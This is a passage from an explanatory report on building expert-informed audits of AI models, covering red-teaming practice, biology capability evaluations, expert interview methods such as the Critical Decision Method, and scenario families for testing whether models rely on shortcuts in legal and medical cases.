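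A typical record contains the prompt, the model's output, a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. OpenAI can turn these records into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate many more prompts based on the testers' own. A classifier then checked whether the language model that prepared requests for DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten each prompt that broke the rules.

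OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red-teaming, which tests particular safeguards, from what the company calls subject-matter expert probing. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave experts a version that would answer any request. The experts worked through their own biology scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Outside organisations also run their own evaluations or review OpenAI's methods.

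OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, and payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Under the contract excerpts it has released, the assessors' work product is confidential. An auditor who accepted similar terms might need the developer's permission to publish the experts' scenarios and reasons, which outsiders must see to check the verdict. She should settle what she can publish before recruiting anybody.

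### Red-teaming in 2026

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on human testers. Some asked for no particular expertise, while others required licensed professionals. Testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to detailed categories within one area of risk. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit the harms an exercise can find, so anyone reporting the results should publish the instructions too. The same applies to audits, since a lawyer whose instructions mention only invented court cases is unlikely to bring up mislabelled workers.

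Recruiting participants can take a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether an unreleased model gave people more help than the internet with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Over 7,000 people were invited, and more than 2,000 registered. The researchers asked about degrees, coursework and experience with language models, checked every registrant by hand, and ended up with 527 usable teams. They deliberately chose non-specialists, but the same screening method would work for specialists. They also recorded knowledge of the field separately from experience with language models. An auditor should do the same, so that she doesn't mistake skill at prompting for legal expertise.

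*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes another project that year, in which Anthropic rewrote the rules that a filter on its Fable 5 model uses to separate permitted biology from restricted biology. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the changes. This work resembles an audit more than ordinary red-teaming does, because it and an audit both require experts to say where a line should fall. But experts commenting on written rules may leave out knowledge they would reveal when judging a specific case, as the builders of expert systems discovered.

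### The Virology Capabilities Test

Test writers can also start from the practical problems that specialists solve. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio uses to evaluate AI models, does this for laboratory work with viruses. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025), a member of SecureBio's AI team, explains that each question describes a laboratory problem and gives the information needed to solve it. The model has to decide which factors the researcher should change and which are irrelevant. A harmless question in the same style might describe baker's yeast that has stopped growing, list several recent changes in the laboratory, and ask which one to reverse.

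According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions, 172 require images, so a model that reads only text can be tested on just 107. A text-only audit could likewise miss much of what specialists notice by eye.

Cai says SecureBio designs each test to measure one specific capability, which is also a good rule for audit questions. It helps to ask which factors matter, because the answer is closer to a decisive fact than a risk rating is. But a model could still choose the right factor because it was trained on text about a similar problem, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, already matched the median virologist on questions in their own specialty.

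To build an audit from such a question, an expert would have to identify the detail that points to the answer and then change it. For example, if the laboratory replaced its incubator yesterday and the yeast stopped growing overnight, the new incubator is the obvious suspect. If growth had stopped a week earlier, the new incubator could not be the cause. A model that reasons about timing should then change its answer, but one that has only learned to link incubators with failed growth will not.

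### From a failure to an audit scenario

Much of this practice would work for audits, including the recruitment, written instructions, pairing of specialists with model researchers, and repeatable tests. The records, however, would need more detail. Suppose a lawyer on a red team asks a model about a courier whose contract describes her as an independent contractor, even though the company sets her hours and doesn't allow her to send a substitute. The model classifies her as a contractor. The lawyer saves the prompt and the answer, files them under employment law, and marks the risk as high.

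OpenAI or Anthropic could use this record of the model's failure to check whether the next model fails in the same way, but the record doesn't explain the failure. The model may have relied on the label, misunderstood the rule about substitutes, or assumed that all couriers are contractors.

An auditor would also ask the lawyer for her reason, which is that the company's control over the work outweighs the label. The auditor would then ask for the nearest case the lawyer would decide differently, perhaps the same courier with the same contract, but free to choose her hours and send somebody else. Another version could keep the company's control and change only the label to "employee". If the model reasons as the lawyer does, some part of its activations that affects the answer should change with the company's control but not with the label.

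Red teams also concentrate on failures, but a shortcut produces mostly correct answers. A model that reads only the label will classify most couriers correctly, and a red team has little reason to save those cases. An auditor should save some of them and ask experts to explain them along with the failures.

An audit also needs deeper access to the model than red teaming does. A lawyer can red-team a model through a chat window, but researchers auditing it need its activations, so they must either use an open model or get the developer's cooperation. Red-teamers react to the model's answers, whereas an auditor should have the lawyer write down her own judgement and reason before she reads the model's, because a fluent wrong answer might persuade her.

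## Interviewing experts to uncover how they judge cases

An employment lawyer can correctly judge whether a courier is an employee and still explain poorly how she reached that judgement. If an auditor asks how she decides, she will probably recite the legal test: who controls the work, whether the person can send a substitute, and who bears the financial risk. A model trained on textbooks can repeat the same list. The auditor will learn more by asking the lawyer about the last courier case that surprised her, because she then has to say what she read, what she suspected and what changed her mind.

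Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods that uncover the cues, judgements and strategies behind skilled work. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024), a guide for management researchers, explains that these methods use critical incidents to find out what a person noticed and thought, whereas older interviews about such incidents mainly record what the person did. The guide recommends them for complex, uncertain work in which the thinking is hard to observe or put into words.

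### Why general questions work badly

*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), a report for the US Army, uses studies of fire commanders to explain how experts make decisions. Klein and MacGregor think an experienced commander recognises a fire as typical of some kind, rather than comparing options as standard theories of decision-making assume. The recognition tells him what he can achieve, what to watch for, what will probably happen next and how to respond. He may imagine carrying out that response, and he considers a second one only if the first won't work. So if an interviewer asks how he chose between his options, he has to describe a comparison he never made.

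Experts also tend to answer general questions by describing ordinary cases. Klein and MacGregor argue that expertise often shows only in unusual cases, because many trained people can handle the routine work. A commander who describes how he fights fires in general will leave out the unusual fire that a less experienced officer would have misread.

An auditor can learn the general rules from documents before interviewing experts. When Hoffman studied experts who interpret aerial photographs, he read up on the basic concepts first because asking them "What is limestone?" would have wasted their time. Reading first also helps an auditor notice when an expert departs from the textbook. Some of these departures break official rules, so experts may describe them only if the auditor promises confidentiality.

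### The Critical Decision Method

In the Critical Decision Method, an interviewer takes an expert through one past incident several times, asking more specific questions each time. Klein and his colleagues developed it with fire commanders, then used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and data analysts. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes its use with programmers who were experts at debugging complex systems.

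The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident. Klein and MacGregor usually looked for one from the previous three months, although they found that people could remember vivid incidents clearly after a year or more. They wanted cases where someone less experienced might have failed, and they asked about the expert's own errors. The expert then tells the story with few interruptions.

Suppose the lawyer chooses the case of a courier whose contract allowed her to send a substitute. In Britain, a genuine right to do so counts against employee status, so the lawyer first thought the courier had a weak claim. She changed her mind after reading messages in which a manager refused both substitutes the courier had proposed.

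On the next pass, the lawyer and the auditor build a timeline that shows what she knew at each point. Klein and MacGregor distinguish information that adds detail to an expert's view of a situation from information that overturns it. A rota with fixed hours, for example, might have made the lawyer look more closely at the company's control, whereas the messages made her drop one conclusion and adopt another. Reversals like this are especially valuable for an audit because whatever caused them may be the decisive fact.

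The auditor then asks about each turning point. Klein and MacGregor's questions cover the expert's goals, the information she used, her confidence in it, the other options, and the mistakes a less experienced person might make. In the final pass, the auditor asks "what if" questions. In a study of wildland firefighters, Klein and MacGregor found it useful to ask what might have happened if the firefighter had not taken some action, because the answer revealed what he had expected and why he acted.

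The table adapts these questions to the courier. Klein and MacGregor designed their probes for training and decision aids, so using the answers to fill in an audit record is a proposal.

| Probe | The lawyer's answer | Field of the audit record |
|---|---|---|
| What were you trying to find out? | Whether she had employment rights | Question |
| What did you notice, and where? | The manager's messages refusing both substitutes | Decisive fact |
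| What did you conclude, and why? | She had a good claim, because her right to send a substitute existed only on paper | Reference judgement and reason |
| What else could you have concluded? | That she was a contractor, as the contract said | Competing judgement |
| What would a trainee have missed? | He would have read the clause and stopped | Shortcut |
| What if the manager had accepted both substitutes? | Her claim would have been much weaker | Contrasting scenario |

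Klein and MacGregor also ask about similar past incidents. One commander ordered a crowd back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. A lawyer who remembers a similar courier could likewise give the auditor a second case.

For a first meeting, Hoffman provides a shorter version called the recent case walkthrough. The expert describes her latest problem step by step, corrects a timeline and answers questions about what she knew. The walkthrough is easier to arrange because she doesn't have to search her memory for a suitable incident, but her latest problem may have been routine.

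### What neonatal nurses noticed

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the method to study how nurses detect necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that kills part of a newborn's bowel. Militello cites a death rate of 20 to 40%. Early detection is critical but difficult, because any baby in intensive care is likely to show each of the early signs at some point.

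Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 less experienced ones from three hospitals, for an hour and a half to two hours each. She first asked for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease, then for one in which the nurse's suspicion had been wrong, and one in which the nurse had missed the disease or blamed something else. An auditor should copy this sequence. If she collects only successes, she will learn which signs raise an expert's suspicion but not what a false alarm looks like.

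The interviews produced knowledge that the nursing textbooks lacked. The books usually listed signs without separating early from late ones, and concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses also watched the rest of the baby for changes in colour, activity and breathing. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, made an experienced nurse slightly suspicious, so she looked for more. If she saw two or more of those signs together with signs of infection, she usually notified a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant the baby needed immediate attention.

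An audit could test whether a model combines signs as the nurses do. One chart might describe a baby with a slightly swollen belly and milk left in the stomach. A second could add grey skin and more frequent pauses in breathing. A model that combines the signs should rate the second baby as much more at risk, whereas one that uses only abdominal signs would rate both the same.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced nurses and the less experienced ones. She suggests that the second group had too much experience, since all of its members had at least two years in nursing. That group also had only five nurses, so the study could have missed a real difference. For auditors, this means that an interview can uncover useful knowledge without showing that only experts have it.

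### Reliability

Before comparing the nurses' accounts, Militello divided them into 117 changes in how a nurse saw the situation, an average of 3.8 per incident. Two people independently classified a random sample of 24 changes. Militello measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If coders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.8 means they agreed on 90% of the items.

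Agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.81 for the cues a nurse mentioned and 0.82 for her level of concern, but only 0.50 for her actions. One person then coded everything else. This suggests that readers can extract cues from a transcript fairly consistently, which is reassuring for an auditor looking for decisive facts. But agreement about what the nurses said doesn't show that they remembered events accurately.

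The evidence from nursing is also thin. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a conference presentation, reports that a search found only eight separate nursing studies using the method. Five of them investigated the cues and other factors nurses use.

### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

A Critical Decision Method interview requires a skilled interviewer who knows when to press for more. Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, published in 1998, is a simpler set of methods for people with no training in cognitive psychology. Militello (2026), who helped develop it, describes three interviews in the doctoral thesis *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*.

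The first interview produces a task diagram. The interviewer asks the expert to divide a task into a few broad steps and say which ones require difficult judgements. A biologist might divide a drug experiment into preparing the cells, adding the drug, measuring survival and interpreting the result, then identify the last step as the difficult one. The auditor can then spend the remaining time on interpretation.

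In the second interview, the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for examples of different kinds of expertise. Hoffman's version includes questions about noticing something wrong, improvising, and seeing what others missed. Another question is whether the expert ever disagreed with what the data or equipment indicated. The biologist might remember an experiment in which the treated cells died, but every treated sample had been at the edge of the plate, where liquid evaporates faster. An auditor could write two versions of that experiment, one with the treated samples at the edge and one with them spread across the plate, and check whether the model draws a different conclusion.

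In the simulation interview, the expert works through a case that the interviewer supplies. At each important point, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what she thinks is happening, which cues led her to think so, and what errors a novice might make. Several experts can work through the same case, so the auditor can compare their answers directly, which she can't do when each expert recalls a different incident. But the case contains only the details its author thought to include. For example, a biologist can't notice where the samples were on the plate if the case doesn't mention it.

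The auditor then combines the answers in a cognitive demands table. According to Brown and colleagues, the table can record what was difficult, how the expert overcame it, which errors are common, and which cues and strategies helped. The biologist's entry might list "deciding whether the drug killed the cells" as the difficulty, "blaming the drug whenever treated cells die" as the common error, and the position of the samples as the cue. The common error is a possible shortcut for the audit to test.

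### Watching experts work

An expert can also think aloud while working on a case, which relies less on memory. In *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2021) interviewed four data scientists about how they learned unfamiliar fields. One had watched disaster-recovery specialists label data line by line and explain their thinking as they went. Another tried this with legal experts, but the explanations required too much background knowledge to follow.

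Thinking aloud shows the order in which an expert takes in facts, but it may reveal little about fast recognition. A radiologist who sees a fracture at once will name it without describing how she recognized it. Talking may also make her work more slowly and methodically than usual.

The purpose of an interview affects what counts as a good record. *BC Protocol* (2026), which is about collecting experts' reasoning to train language models, notes that older methods aimed for precise, complete if-then rules, whereas its own method aims for natural, complete chains of reasoning. An auditor needs less than either. A halting remark such as "no, wait, he refused both of them" is enough if it identifies the fact that reversed the lawyer's judgement.

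### Comparing and changing cases

In a sorting task, experts group cases. In a repertory grid, the interviewer presents three cases at a time and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. A security reviewer might see three functions that send commands to a database. The first uses text from a web form, the second uses the name of an uploaded file, and the third uses text that the programmer wrote. She pairs the first two because an outsider controls the text. The interviewer then asks her to rate all the remaining functions on that distinction, and repeats the process with three new cases.

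The grid reveals distinctions in the expert's own words, including some she might consider too obvious to mention. It doesn't show whether a distinction affects her decisions. For example, she might separate old functions from new ones without thinking that age makes a function unsafe. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of cases. Ten cases contain 120 possible sets of three, so interviewers have to select some.

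The data scientist on the legal project in Park and colleagues' study used a more direct method, asking the experts to change a case as little as possible until its label changed, then discussing the reasons. This helped the team find the parts of a case that should matter most to their model. This technique is probably the easiest to adapt for an audit, because it produces two nearly identical cases with different labels.

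Park and colleagues built this technique into a tool called Ziva, along with four other ways for experts to justify a label. They tested it with 12 people in a laboratory and 88 online, who acted as experts on restaurant reviews. Participants who picked out keywords felt more successful than those who used other methods, but found the work more stressful. Keywords would be a poor choice for most audits. If a lawyer highlights "substitute", the auditor can't tell whether the lawyer relied on the clause or on the manager's refusal to honour it.

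### Criticizing a model's answer

Experts can also respond to a model's mistakes. Another data scientist in Park and colleagues' study released a sports model before it was ready, then discussed its errors with the experts who found them. This takes little preparation, and mistakes can jog an expert's memory, as they did when people built expert systems.

The model's answer may limit what the lawyer talks about. If it discusses the courier's hours at length, she may correct that discussion and never mention the substitutes. This is another reason for her to give her own account first.

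In the table, only the time for the Critical Decision Method comes from a study, Militello's study of the nurses. The other times are rough estimates and don't include time for analysis.

| Method | What it reveals best | Expert's time | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Decision Method | The fact that changed an expert's mind | 1.5 to 2 hours | Hindsight, and a bias towards dramatic cases |
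| Applied Cognitive Task Analysis | Which steps need judgement, and how novices fail | Three interviews of about an hour | Supplied cases that lack important details |
| Thinking aloud | The order in which an expert uses facts | As long as the task | Silence about fast recognition |
| Repertory grid | Distinctions in the expert's own words | 1 to 2 hours for ten cases | Distinctions that never affect a decision |
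| Smallest change | Where one judgement gives way to another | 5 to 15 minutes per case | Unrealistic cases |
| Criticizing an answer | Knowledge that a mistake brings to mind | 5 to 15 minutes per answer | Attention to whatever the model mentioned |

With two or three hours of an expert's time, an auditor could reasonably conduct one Critical Decision Method interview, ask for the smallest change to the case that would reverse the expert's judgement, and finish with a few model answers.

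### Reasons invented afterwards

An expert who recognised a situation in seconds may not know which cue she responded to. If an interviewer asks, she can name a plausible one, and a detailed timeline will make her account more convincing but not more accurate. Klein and MacGregor concede that cues were particularly difficult to obtain when decisions were based on recognition, and easier when people had had time to deliberate. Knowing the outcome can also distort an expert's memory. A nurse who later learned that a baby had bowel disease may remember its grey skin as more alarming than it seemed at the time.

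Klein and MacGregor report that the people they interviewed were almost always pleased with the accuracy of the finished accounts. This is weak evidence that the accounts are accurate, because someone who has unknowingly invented a reason will also recognise it as her own.

An auditor can test a reported cue on new cases. Suppose a nurse says she called the doctor because a baby's skin was grey. The auditor writes ten pairs of charts in which the only difference is whether the baby's skin is grey, mixes them with other charts, and asks nurses who weren't interviewed how concerned they would be. If they are more concerned about the grey baby in nine pairs, skin colour affects how nurses judge such cases, whether or not the first nurse remembered correctly. If the ratings barely differ within pairs, the auditor should drop the cue or test it in combination with others.

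That test shows whether nurses use grey skin as a cue, but not whether it predicts the disease. To find that out, the auditor would need the records of babies who did and did not develop the disease. Militello compared the nurses' accounts with textbooks but reports no check against such records.

In her later thesis, Militello describes using incidents from Critical Decision Method interviews to train paediatricians to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She reports that the training improved recognition and patients' outcomes. This is some indirect evidence that the interviews captured something useful, although practice in realistic simulations might have helped even if some of the remembered cues were wrong.

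The nurses also relied on a baby's "look", which is hard to test in writing. A chart note that the baby "looks unwell" already contains the judgement the nurse was supposed to make, so a model that raises the alarm has only repeated that judgement. An auditor working with text should prefer cues she can describe without stating the conclusion.

### Interviews by language models

Experts' time is scarce. One data scientist told Park and colleagues that experts were available for about an hour a week. Researchers have therefore tried using language models for parts of the interviewer's job, but most of the recent studies involve software requirements or members of the public rather than specialists explaining difficult cases.

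Models can write good individual questions. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compared follow-up questions written by GPT-4o and by people for interviews about what software should do. The model's questions were about as clear, relevant and informative as the human ones. When the researchers had it address common interviewer mistakes, its questions received higher ratings than the human ones. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) also includes a probe that moves a person from a general memory to one detailed event, as the Critical Decision Method does at the start.

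Automating the whole interview is harder. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) lists faults that earlier studies found in automated interviewers, including inappropriate follow-ups and little progress towards deeper questions. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026), interviewers with AI assistance covered more of their script and obtained a higher proportion of detailed requirements, but focused on fewer topics. That tradeoff may suit software design better than an audit, where the most valuable answer may be about something that nobody put in the script, such as the position of samples on a plate.

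In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether interviews by a language model captured how people make decisions. The model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions about their lives and then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants also answered 25 moral and social dilemmas, and the researchers had another model, GPT-5, predict those answers from the transcripts.

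The model predicted the person's choice correctly 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for simply choosing the most popular answer among the other participants. Among the 26 people who answered both tailored and fixed follow-up questions, the tailored ones did no better. A different model then examined 453 of the wrong predictions and, for 85% of them, found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives.

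The participants were not experts, and the dilemmas had no correct answers. The interviewer had also tried to elicit concrete stories, so abstract questions alone don't explain the failure. The stories were about each person's life in general, not the kinds of choices the researchers wanted to predict. If an audit is about couriers, this supports interviewing a lawyer about couriers, because an hour on her career and values would probably reveal little about how she judges a substitution clause.

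### Transcripts and the behaviour of experts

Models can also analyse completed interviews. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used small Llama models to assign descriptive labels, or codes, to 21 interviews with survivors of firearm violence. Human coders spent an average of 12 hours each and produced 41 initial codes, which they reduced to 11. Across 118 runs, the models produced an average of about 3,000 codes. The best runs captured all 11 of the human codes, but a list of thousands is likely to include most themes, and a person still has to find the few that matter.

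Running a model several times doesn't solve this problem. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can code a passage the same way every time and still be wrong. Repeated runs do help find passages that the model codes differently from run to run, which a person should check. For an audit, the expert should also confirm any decisive fact that a model extracts from her interview.

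A more ambitious approach is to infer an expert's reasoning from what she does rather than from her explanation. Cho, Funk and colleagues tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and built a three-step guide to answering pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues instead took 320 short tutoring conversations, each with a reply from a novice and one from an expert, and asked GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking process from them.

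They then compared GPT-4o's guide with the one from the interviews. GPT-4o used each guide to write replies to new mistakes and scored the replies from 0 to 10. Replies based on its own guide scored 0.25 points higher. In a second experiment, 91 novice tutors used GPT-4o's guide and 87 used the interview guide. GPT-4o's guide brought novices' scores about half a point closer to the experts' scores.

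The advantage was clearest in how caring the replies were, and there was no significant difference in how useful they were. The guide from the interviews does mention encouraging and motivating pupils, but only among many options, whereas the model's guide has separate steps for acknowledging a pupil's effort and ending with encouragement. The difference may therefore be in emphasis rather than in something the experts failed to say. The model may not have learned that emphasis from the experts either, since a guide GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations also included two steps about the pupil's feelings. The scoring is also open to doubt, because GPT-4o rated replies based on the model's guide 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate a sample as a check, but a scale that places experts below the model is a poor measure of how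 well the model has captured their expertise.

The approach could still help an auditor prepare. The auditor could use a model to find possible patterns in a lawyer's past advice, such as treating substitution clauses differently when a company has refused a substitute, and then ask the lawyer about two such cases. The auditor should not use a pattern in the audit as the lawyer's reason until the lawyer has confirmed it and other lawyers have judged new cases that test it. Otherwise the auditor might measure one model against another model's output about how lawyers think, and both models could rely on the same shortcut.

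## Turning interview records into scenarios

Suppose an auditor interviews a doctor about a patient like the breathless traveller in Barez's example, and the doctor says he thought of a clot because the patient had flown. The auditor can't write a scenario from that remark yet, because a flight can involve dry air, a crowded cabin, a change of time zone and hours of sitting still, and the doctor hasn't said which of these matters. She should ask whether he would worry as much about someone who had flown for forty minutes, or who had spent ten hours on a coach. If only the coach journey would worry him, the deciding fact is the sitting, and he mentioned the flight as shorthand for it.

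### The scenario record

The auditor can store the answers in a record with eight fields. This format is a proposal, and the table shows a completed record for the patient who flew.

| Field | What it contains | Entry for the breathless patient |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Everything the model will read | A woman of 45 has had a cough and been short of breath since yesterday. Her pulse is 88. She took a ten-hour flight two days ago. |
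| Reference judgement | The expert's answer and reason | Her doctor should consider a lung clot before settling on an infection, because she recently sat still for hours. |
| Decisive fact | The fact that should change the judgement | Recent prolonged immobility |
| Irrelevant details | Details that should make no difference | Her job, the airline, the weather when she landed |
| Rival shortcut | A pattern that usually gives the same answer | If a note about breathlessness contains the word "flight", suspect a clot. |
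| Edit that should change the judgement | A small change that removes the decisive fact | Her brother took the flight instead. |
| Edit that should not | A change that keeps the decisive fact but removes what the shortcut relies on | She has a leg in plaster and has not flown. |
| Predicted internal difference | What should differ in the activations, written down before anyone looks | A signal for clot risk is stronger when she flew or has a leg in plaster than when her brother flew. |

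The doctor should approve the details meant to be irrelevant as well as the decisive fact, because an auditor might not realize that one of them matters. For example, the reason for a trip matters if the patient flew abroad for an operation, since surgery and long flights both raise the risk of a clot.

The two edits detect different faults. If the advice stays the same when the brother takes the flight, the model may be reacting to the word "flight". If the model stops considering a clot when a plaster cast replaces the flight, it may have learned that flights are dangerous without learning why.

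### Four versions of one patient

If the auditor compares a patient who flew with one who didn't, the risk and the word "flight" change together, so an internal signal that distinguishes the two notes could reflect either the decisive fact or the shortcut. She therefore needs a scenario family, a set of scenarios made from one case by changing one or two things at a time. Here she varies immobility and the mention of a flight independently, which gives four versions.

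| Version | Sentence in the note | Patient recently immobile? | Flight mentioned? | Signal for clot risk | Signal for the word "flight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | She took a ten-hour flight two days ago. | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Plaster | She has had a leg in plaster for two weeks. | Yes | No | High | Low |
| Brother's flight | Her brother took a ten-hour flight two days ago. | No | Yes | Low | High |
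| Neither | She has been at work as usual. | No | No | Low | Low |

The rest of the note stays the same. In every version the patient has a normal pulse, no swelling in her legs, no cancer and no earlier clot, and she isn't coughing up blood, because any of these could change a doctor's suspicion on its own.

Real signals may fit neither column. If the signal is high only in the flight version, the model may treat air travel as a risk without connecting it to other kinds of immobility. A high signal for the brother's flight might mean the model lost track of who flew, which is a reading error rather than a medical one. The auditor can check by adding a version in which the patient herself took a forty-minute flight.

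The family also can't distinguish a signal for clot risk from one for immobility, since both should be high in the flight and plaster versions. A patient who walks to work every day but has had a clot before would separate them, because her risk is raised even though she hasn't been immobile.

The auditor should write several sets of four notes and record her prediction before searching the model, because many features can match a single set by chance. If a feature's four values fell in random order, the flight and plaster versions would have the two highest values one time in six. Basu and colleagues had 3,695 candidate features in Qwen, so about 600 of them would match the clot-risk pattern by chance. If the auditor required the same pattern in five independently written sets, she would expect fewer than one chance match. The real numbers would differ, because most features are inactive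 on any given note and rewritten notes are never fully independent.

### Checking the medicine

The flight and plaster versions don't carry equal weight in clinical guidance. According to NICE's 2023 summary of its guideline, a flight adds no points to the Wells score for lung clots, whereas more than three days of immobilisation adds 1.5. A separate Wells score for leg clots includes 1 point for a recent plaster cast.

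The scenario should ask whether the doctor needs to consider a lung clot, not which test to order, because the correct test can differ between the two women. Suppose the doctor thinks a clot is more likely than any other explanation, which adds 3 points. The woman who flew has a total of 3, so the guideline classes a clot as "unlikely" and she has a blood test. The woman in plaster reaches 4.5 if her doctor counts the plaster as immobilisation. That is above the cut-off of 4, so she goes straight to a CT scan. A model that correctly chose different tests for them could appear to fail. The auditor should predict only that the signal is higher for both women than in the other two versions.

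Other guidance supports the basic contrast. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, lists recent immobilisation as a strong risk factor for a lung clot. Endovascular Today reports that a 2026 American guideline on lung clots includes recommendations on reducing risk during journeys of five hours or more. Those recommendations would cover a ten-hour journey but not a forty-minute one.

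A clinician still has to settle some details. A woman who gets about on crutches may not count as immobile, so the plaster version might need to mention that she has spent most of the fortnight in a chair. The auditor could also add a ten-hour coach journey, which matches the flight more closely. The brother should live in another town, because if he shared the patient's house he could have brought an infection home from the airport, and the model would then have a good reason to respond to his flight.

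### The welfare-benefit experiments

Testing one condition at a time has a precedent in research on AI and law. In 1993 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon trained small neural networks to decide invented claims for a welfare benefit. He had written the rules for these claims, so he knew exactly what a network should have learned. Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021).

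The benefit paid for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. Claimants had to be of pensionable age (60 for women and 65 for men), have paid at least four of their last five contributions, be married to the patient, be in the UK, and have no more than £3,000. They also had to live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient was staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient was an out-patient. Each case had 12 relevant values, such as age and distance, and 52 meaningless ones.

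Bench-Capon's networks decided about 99% of ordinary test cases correctly without properly learning the rules on age and distance. The ineligible claimants in those cases failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions, so a network that checked only four conditions could still get 98.95% of cases right.

Steging and colleagues measured the gap with test sets in which claimants met every condition except possibly the one under test. They also trained networks on tailored cases, in which each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The table gives approximate accuracies.

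| Training cases | Ordinary test | Test with one failed condition | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 2,400 tailored | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 50,000 tailored | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

On the distance test, networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases did no better than chance. On the age test, they were less accurate than a rule that refuses everyone, which would be right for the 57.5% of claimants who were ineligible. Training on twenty times as many ordinary cases helped less than training on 2,400 tailored ones.

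Even with tailored training, a network could learn a rule only partly. After such training, Bench-Capon's networks scored about 98% on cases with one failed condition, yet they began granting the benefit to women at about 45 and to men at about 50. In the replication by Steging and colleagues, the thresholds moved to 60 and 65 with 50,000 tailored cases. An auditor should therefore include cases near a boundary, such as flights of three, five and seven hours, if experts can say where the boundary lies.

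When Steging and colleagues removed the meaningless values and every rule except those on age and distance, the networks learned both rules almost perfectly, even from ordinary cases. So the networks could learn the two rules, but the other conditions in the full problem had made those rules nearly unnecessary. The same could happen in medicine. If most patients with clots in the training text have several warning signs, a model could ignore immobility and still usually be right.

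Steging and colleagues found a similar fault using a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they caused. They reduced the law to ten yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 1,024 ways. Networks trained on about a third of those combinations scored 98 to 99% on ordinary tests. Another test checked whether the networks had learned that a person must pay only if the act can be attributed to that person. They scored 91 to 94%, but answering "must pay" every time would have scored 87.5%. In the cases where nobody should have had to pay, the most complex networks gave an average output of 0.875, when the right output was 0.

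These experiments are good evidence that a network can score well on ordinary test cases without having learned a rule, and that expert-designed cases can expose the missing rule. They are weaker evidence about interpretability audits, because the networks were tiny and read lists of values instead of text, and the researchers tested only the networks' outputs. Steging and colleagues also leave open how to construct dedicated test sets in general. The scenario record is one way to construct them when the rules come from an interview instead of a programmer.

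### Five checks on the scenarios

The checks below are proposals, in the order an auditor would carry them out.

The auditor should begin with a blind review, in which a second expert reads only the facts and writes down a judgement and the fact it depended on. An expert who reads all four versions will see what the auditor is varying, so the auditor should mix them with unrelated cases or give each version to a different reviewer. A reviewer might want to rule out a clot even in the patient who has been at work as usual, because sudden breathlessness always worries him. In such cases, the auditor should ask for a level of concern from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no. If the reviewer relies on a fact other than the one being varied, the scenario isn't ready to be used for marking a model.

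The next check is a text baseline, a classifier that uses only the words of the notes. If it can sort the notes by clot risk, a probe that does the same may have learned only the wording. The four sentences in the table above would fail this check. The word "flight" alone isn't enough to sort them, but a classifier could sort all four correctly by adding a point for "flight", adding a point for "plaster" and subtracting one for "brother", without identifying who had sat still.

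The auditor can fix this by using the same words in both members of a pair:

- She took a ten-hour flight this week, while her brother worked as usual.
- Her brother took a ten-hour flight this week, while she worked as usual.
- She had a leg in plaster this week, while her brother worked as usual.
- Her brother had a leg in plaster this week, while she worked as usual.

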